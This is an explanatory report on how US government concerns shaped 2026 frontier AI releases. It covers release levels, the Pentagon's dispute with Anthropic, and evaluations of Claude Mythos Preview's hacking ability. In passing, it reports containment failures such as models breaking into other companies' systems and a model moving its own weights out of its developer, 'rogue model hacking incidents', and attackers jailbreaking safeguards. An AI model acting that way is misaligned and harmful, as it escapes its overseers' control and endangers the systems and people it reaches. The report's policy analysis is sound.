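# How US Government Concerns about Containment and Misuse Shape the Release of Frontier AI Models

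## How frontier models are released and who in Washington can intervene

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also build such models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China.

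For most of frontier AI's history, American developers decided for themselves when a model was ready and who could use it. In 2026 the federal government began to influence those decisions, chiefly because the newest models had become good at breaking into computer systems. Officials used export-control orders, informal requests, bans on government purchases and a nominally voluntary review. Several states also had safety laws. Companies were holding some models back on their own initiative too, so it is often hard to tell whether the government's caution or the company's determined a given release. The government's influence depends largely on the kind of release planned and on which officials have the power to stop it.

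### Degrees of release

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a release decision is largely about who gets the weights and who gets only the answers. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks six levels of release from fully closed to fully open. Four options are enough to describe the events of 2026: internal use, limited release, general release and open weights.

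Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them to customers, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months. Outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks before its launch, though OpenAI's own testing may have lasted longer. Staff sometimes work with versions that lack the usual protections, and an internal model may have access to the company's code and training systems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that governments see little of this stage. A developer can switch off an internal model at any moment, but cannot undo damage already done or retrieve a copy of the weights that a thief, or the model itself, has moved out of the company.

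In a limited release, the developer makes the model available only to selected organisations, often before a general release. The developer, the government or both may choose these trusted partners. Anthropic took this route in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to a small set of organisations for cybersecurity work. The practice is older than the current models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms with outside partners. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can cut off a partner, but it cannot fully check whether partners share their passwords or screens. Once the weights leave its servers, it has little control over who uses the model. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only as a hosted service, but whose weights leaked 12 days later.

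General release means that any customer can use the model, usually through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The developer keeps the weights, which for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are usually on servers in the United States. Foreign customers can therefore use a model without possessing it, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* points out in discussing export law. The developer can tighten filters, watch for suspicious use, close accounts or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after an export-control order in June 2026. Withdrawal only stops future use, so an attacker would still know about any software flaw they had already found with the model.

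With an open model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. A fully open release in Solaiman's sense also includes the training data and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states, "Once released, model weights cannot be recalled." Users can also modify the model to remove its protections. Copies cross borders freely, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open models as an international problem. One limit on their use is size, since few people own hardware that can run the largest models.

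*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models are six months to a year behind closed ones. On one set of questions testing practical knowledge relevant to biological risks, gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI published in August 2025, scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. If the lag holds and other developers keep publishing weights, withholding a closed model from the public only delays wide access to its abilities by some months.

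### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train the model to decline certain requests. Filters called safety classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially harmful requests or answers. Developers can adjust them without retraining the main model. Monitoring looks for patterns of suspicious use across many conversations. Developers combine these layers because each sometimes fails.

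A classifier can let harmful requests through if it is too loose, or block legitimate work if it is too strict. Hacking requests are especially hard to classify because an engineer repairing a program and an intruder attacking it may use the same words to ask for help finding a flaw. Solaiman saw a similar problem with image filters, which may be unable to tell sexual content from nonsexual nudity.

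A jailbreak is a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It is narrow if it unlocks one behaviour and universal if it unlocks a whole class. An official who hears of a new jailbreak needs to know which kind it is, because a narrow one may be a defect that the developer can patch, while a universal one can remove the protection that the decision to release the model relied on. Safeguards will sometimes fail. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarises tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts, even though training methods had improved during the year. That figure predates the models at issue in 2026, and it concerns skilled attackers, who are a small share of users.

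Developers can repair a closed model after someone discovers a jailbreak, but they can't reliably do the same for an open model once it is released, so its protections have to be built in beforehand. The *Singapore Consensus* identifies careful filtering of the training data, so that the model never learns the dangerous material, as the protection that is currently hardest to remove after release.

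### Three grounds for government concern

Misuse means people using a model to cause harm. Claude Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington, could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Delaney and colleagues recount that Anthropic decided against general release because it believed attackers would use the model against major operating systems and browsers. In such a case the model does what its user wants, so the remedies are to limit who can use it or to strengthen the safeguards.

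A containment failure occurs when a model acts outside the environment its developer meant to confine it to. For example, an agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) might break into another company's computers during a test. Such a failure needs no malicious user and can happen before release, so restricting which customers get the model does little to prevent it. By August 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) was citing "numerous recently disclosed rogue model hacking incidents" as a reason for Congress to act.

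Officials have also objected when a model or its developer refuses a use. Early in 2026 Anthropic sought to restrict how the armed forces could use Claude in surveillance and autonomous weapons. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, a newsletter article from May, reports that the White House rejected these restrictions and barred the military from using the model at all. Officials can also object to what a model says. An order that President Trump signed in January 2025 called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunctions and systemic effects on society, and a company's refusal to serve a customer on the customer's terms fits none of these categories. But the dispute over military use involved the same company as the first big security cases, which makes the government's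 motives in those cases harder to judge.

### From reporting duties to voluntary tests

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 gave the government its first broad view of frontier models under development. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans, who held the model weights, and how the weights were protected (Federal Register, 2023). Developers also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. The tests were to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, and self-replication.

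Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, the reporting duties applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Companies with very large computing clusters had to report them too. A company had to tell the government what its tests had found, but the reporting provisions gave no official the power to delay a release. Semafor later described the Biden rules as "requiring safety reviews of frontier models", which makes them sound stronger than they were. For open models, the order called for a public consultation and a report.

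Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his new term. It was one of 78 actions revoked by the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). A later order, published in the Federal Register (2025) at the end of that month, required officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered American AI "dominance".

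The Trump administration kept one part of the earlier policy, the government's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The US AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed them on 29 August 2024. They gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as not legally binding. The Trump administration renegotiated them and renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

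On 5 May 2026 CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the announcement came a month after Anthropic made the abilities of Mythos Preview public, and one day after reports that the White House was considering some form of clearance for new models.

No federal statute requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review in June 2026, explicitly states that it does not impose a licensing requirement. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treated mandatory testing before release as an option still open to Congress. In September, Senate negotiators were seeking to let the federal government block unsafe models but had only a draft bill, according to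 *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, argues that developers in practice need the government's consent to release a model, although no law requires it, and calls this de facto licensing. Whether that description is fair depends partly on what the government can do to a company that declines a request, and agencies' powers to respond differ greatly.

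### Who can give orders

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), another part of the Commerce Department, has the most direct legal power. It runs export controls on civilian and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and can require exporters to obtain a licence first. It can do this without writing a general rule, by sending a single company an "is-informed" letter stating that a specified export needs a licence. The law also treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export, known as a "deemed export".

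The June 2026 order to Anthropic took the form of such a letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had needed no review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026). BIS can issue these letters quickly and with few internal checks, but their legal reach is uncertain. One of Anthropic's customers has sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeds the government's authority, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

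CAISI can test only the models that developers agree to supply, often with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure the models' underlying capabilities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings. A bad result does not block a release, but it can prompt the developer to make changes or give officials elsewhere a reason to act. CAISI also has no statute of its own. A draft bill described in American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* would provide one, but would still not give CAISI the power to approve releases.

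The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and code-breaking agency, decides which models are dangerous enough to need special handling. Under Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026), a model is a covered frontier model if the director determines that its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The label does not oblige a developer to submit the model or delay its release. The Congressional Research Service called this a possible gap because major developers could decline to take part.

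Two White House offices advise on these decisions: the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The order requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, who also heads the science office. Neither office can license or forbid a release, but a White House request carries more weight than its legal powers would suggest. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, and OpenAI did so, two weeks after Commerce had imposed export controls on Anthropic. The Center for American Progress reads those controls as an implicit threat to every other developer. This is an inference from the timing, as OpenAI's public explanation mentioned only the request.

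The Pentagon, or Department of Defense (the administration also calls it the Department of War), acts mainly as a customer. It can set the terms of its own contracts and refuse to buy. It can also try to shut a company out of defence work by designating it a "supply chain risk", a label the administration has defended in court in Anthropic's case. None of this stops a company from selling its model to the public, but the company could lose business and faces pressure to meet the military's expectations of a supplier. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs the national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A developer that reserves the right to refuse certain military uses will have trouble meeting the "controllable" requirement.

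## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses of Claude

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The terms for military use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop both prohibitions. When the company refused, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. No American company had received that label before, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The dispute did not block a release, but it showed other developers what could happen to a company that refused, a few months before the White House began asking for limits on new models.

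### The disputed terms

The fullest public account of the negotiations is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on emails between the two sides. By January 2026, the military's usage policy was already looser than the commercial one, allowing uses such as offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining prohibitions were only contractual promises, because Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. The Pentagon had not treated these prohibitions as a security problem. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years.

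In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a required term in every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

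Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's objections to domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons on 26 February, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a powerful model could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A clause allowing all lawful uses of Claude would therefore permit much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent. Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might become critical to national defence, and objected mainly because current models were not reliable enough to control them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research on the problem.

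The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. The Pentagon said it objected to a supplier deciding which lawful uses to allow. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later declared that Anthropic had proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to request exceptions. A commander could reasonably object to that. But in her order, Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

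Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps to invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that its product was essential. He publicly refused the day before the deadline.

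At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What the designation requires

The Pentagon formalised the decision in two letters dated 3 March, each relying on a different statute, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. One letter cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which applies only to the military. Congress passed the section in 2010 because the globalisation of the computer industry had left military systems open to tampering. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may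 sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it, to spy on or disrupt it. Such systems include those used for intelligence, military command and weapons.

Before excluding a supplier under section 3252, the Secretary must consult procurement officials and obtain a risk assessment. He must then determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. He must also explain to congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work.

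The other letter cited section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, a supplier excluded under that law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. A challenge to a section 3252 designation starts in an ordinary trial court, so Anthropic had to bring two cases over what was essentially one decision.

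The letters were narrower than Hegseth's post. Under section 3252, Anthropic may not supply products or services for national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. The rules exempt equipment that a contractor acquires only incidentally to its contract. A company building a command system for the military would have to remove Claude from that system but could keep using it in an unrelated civilian business. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read the letter the same way and told customers that the vast majority of them were unaffected.

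The office of the Pentagon's chief information officer took a broader view in a memo on 5 March. It gave the Pentagon's departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems and networks, and told them to write the prohibition into all current and future defence contracts. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings.

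Michael gave the reasons for the designation in a four-page memo dated 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of the company's red lines. He also cited Anthropic's contract demands, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and an executive's questions about the use of Claude in an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before use.

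The government did not dispute this, but its lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly sabotage a future version of Claude. They conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so their only remaining argument was that the Pentagon could no longer trust the company.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction against Trump's directive, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

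On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It agreed to hear the case quickly. Whitford (2026) reported in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’* that Judge Karen Henderson described the Pentagon's actions as "spectacular overreach" at the hearing on 19 May.

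Anthropic had also petitioned Hegseth to reconsider, and he rejected the petition in June. The company told the court on 4 June that it had received the decision, and on 24 June the court joined a second Anthropic case to the first.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Judge Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it notice and a hearing. She also found that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage, and that openly insisting on contract terms did not make a company an adversary. Hegseth had asserted that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that he had considered any.

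Much of Lin's reasoning rested on the government's conduct. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was beginning to use it. Officials who really feared sabotage would be unlikely to pursue a deal with Anthropic or work with its new model. However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by giving the order to the agencies.

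On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation 2–1, with Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). In his view, weighing the risks of a new technology was Hegseth's responsibility as Secretary, and he had violated neither the 2018 act nor the Constitution.

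The two rulings can partly coexist because they concern different statutes, and because Lin also considered a government-wide ban and a boycott that were not before the D.C. Circuit. They differ more fundamentally over how much a court should defer. Lin asked whether the evidence supported a fear of sabotage, while the D.C. Circuit majority left far more of that judgment to the Secretary. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when the record of congressional debates points to a different kind of threat.

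On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other federal business and its private dealings with defence companies, though the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

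### OpenAI's contract

Late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to put the company's models on the Pentagon's classified network. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* described the agreement's safety conditions as the same two that Anthropic had insisted on, but the contract language that OpenAI published the next day differs in an important way.

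OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the clause Anthropic had refused, which allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The agreement's restriction on letting the system direct autonomous weapons on its own applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that applied even where the law allowed such use. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later change would not loosen it. However, the published extract gives a date only for the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

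The surveillance terms were similarly tied to existing law at first. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data, the practice Amodei had warned about four days earlier. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a new agreement. The Pentagon thus accepted in writing surveillance limits close to those it had refused Anthropic, though the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument about data collected by accident.

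OpenAI relies more on technical controls than Anthropic did. Its models run only in the cloud, not on field hardware such as drones. The company operates and updates its own safety classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers work with the military. These controls let OpenAI detect and block forbidden uses, which Anthropic could not do. They also give OpenAI more control over its system than Anthropic had over Claude, although Michael's memo had presented a supplier's control during operations as the main danger. This makes it harder to believe that technical risk explains the different treatment of the two companies. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to get the same deal, and told the government that it opposed the designation.

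### Lessons for developers

Developers could conclude that usage restrictions are safer when tied to existing law and backed by controls the company operates, and that they should negotiate quietly. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its public stance and would probably have made a deal with it afterwards. In a brief to her court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage open debate about AI risks.

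Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, far more than its $200 million Pentagon agreement was worth. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The government argued that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company.

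Anthropic nevertheless kept its two restrictions, and the government's interest in Mythos showed that a developer with a useful enough model has some bargaining power. The company's relations with the government stayed difficult, and in June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its newest models.

### Buying power as regulation

The government can also use its purchases to influence what models say. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to give accurate answers and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers. Contracts must make the supplier pay for removing a model if the agency terminates for a breach. Suppliers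 can show how they handle ideological judgments by disclosing documents such as a model's standing instructions. The order allows exceptions for national security systems.

Supporters can argue that contract terms let the government regulate model behaviour without a safety law. Hegseth changed the terms for every future AI contract with one memo in January, while Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier models. A developer that does not want to maintain separate government and public versions of its model may apply the government's terms to everyone.

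Developers can often keep government and public versions of a model separate. Anthropic already had Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial Claude refused some of its requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to make the model usable for its work. This did not require the company to relax its safeguards for the public. Purchasing rules also do not bind developers that do not sell to the government, and they do little to prevent misuse by private customers. They do not necessarily make models safer either, since Hegseth's memo used them to remove restrictions.

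Defenders of the Pentagon usually reply to critics that any buyer may choose its terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of an essential technology. Neither Anthropic nor Judge Lin disputed the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help it switch suppliers.

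Lin distinguished between the government acting as a customer and using its sovereign power. In her view, it could end a contract as any buyer could, but it used sovereign power when it ordered private companies to stop dealing with Anthropic and made a public example of the company to deter others. By that test, the "woke AI" order is easier to defend than Hegseth's boycott, because its penalties apply only to the government's own contracts. But the order's vague standards still let officials decide which answers are ideological, and critics of the later pre-release review of models worry about the same kind of discretion. The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this distinction between customer and sovereign less clear. If it stands, the Pentagon can respond to a company that refuses its terms by excluding it from other contractors' military work as well as from the Pentagon's own purchases.

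## Claude Mythos Preview and other models held back by their developer

On 7 April 2026, four weeks after suing the Pentagon, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to sell to the public. No law or government order required the company to withhold it. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the model as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic attributed this ability to the model's general skill in programming and reasoning, so other developers' models were likely to reach the same level as they improved.

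Within a few weeks, Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It found nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account.

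Anthropic gave two reasons for the limited release. It wanted the organisations behind the most widely used software to fix it before attackers had similar tools. It also lacked safeguards that could detect and block the model's most dangerous answers, and planned to develop them on a less capable Claude Opus model. It aimed to make models of this class available to everyone once the safeguards were good enough. In June Anthropic decided that they were, but in November it decided that they were not good enough for its newer models.

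### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing and chose partners based on the software they were responsible for. The 11 launch partners included Apple, the Linux Foundation, the security company CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned continuing discussions with US officials about the model, but did not mention any role for them in choosing partners.

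The partners searched their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and tested their defences by attacking them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Open-source software often has few paid staff to repair it, so Anthropic also gave $4 million to organisations that support it and let maintainers apply for access.

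Anthropic reported flaws to the software's maintainers and withheld the details until a fix was available. For many unrepaired flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, so that it could later prove what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime.

In October Anthropic moved the partners into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels of access. Security teams outside the original group can now apply to use Anthropic's most capable models with fewer requests blocked, though Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

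### Evidence of hacking ability

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in April. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had solved any of these before April 2025. AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks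 once given access.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished between finding a flaw and writing an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw), two skills that Anthropic's announcement had treated together. For exploits, Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had argued that the two models were equally good, but Epoch found that several comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests on which both models were already near the maximum score.

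The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools.

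Epoch thought the practical gain was probably in separating real flaws from false ones. Mythos Preview could often confirm that a flaw was real by building a working exploit, which saved human reviewers time. The model's improved ability to build exploits matters more for release decisions. Shortly before the June launch, Anthropic reported that its Mythos-class model could sometimes turn a newly published flaw into a working attack in hours or minutes instead of weeks, according to The Hacker News (2026). An attacker with such a model could use a published flaw instead of finding a new one, but would have to act before the victim installs the patch.

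However, a test by the consulting firm Booz Allen suggests that withholding one model offers limited protection. In *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that only Mythos broke all the way into the firm's live test network. A cheap harness (software that guides a model through a task) then closed the gap between Mythos and the others.

By December, two OpenAI models had beaten a much harder test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

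| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulated networks. AISI had expected the test to remain difficult for much longer.

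The conditions favoured the models because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra initial access. AISI has not yet published results on this network for other companies' models, so the test does not show whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic. But the results support OpenAI's assessment that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model in November, and relied on safeguards to make it safe enough for public release. In April, Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public.

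### Was the warning marketing?

In its announcement, Anthropic told potential customers and investors that it had an extraordinarily capable model, but few outsiders could check this. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who accused the company of "planting seeds in the hype garden" and wanted to know how much humans had contributed to the results. According to The Decoder, some researchers also dismissed OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 as a publicity stunt, and the feared harms never appeared.

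A limited release can also have commercial advantages. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that AI companies lose billions on leading models because competitors, mainly in China, copy the models' abilities after release. Competitors usually do this through distillation, which means training a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Withholding a model from the public makes distillation harder, whatever the developer's motive.

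Independent tests contradict much of the claim that Mythos Preview's abilities were exaggerated. AISI tested the model itself, and Epoch concluded that its abilities were more than hype, although Epoch was less sure of the improvement in finding flaws. The warning was based on specific flaws that maintainers confirmed and repaired, unlike the imagined harms of GPT-2. But GPT-5.5 was already close to Mythos Preview on several tests, and its launch did not cause a catastrophe. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, whose video about Mythos Preview some viewers found too alarmist, put the chance that the model's abilities had been overstated at "50/50" (Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*). The warning was probably both largely accurate and good publicity.

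### The effect in Washington

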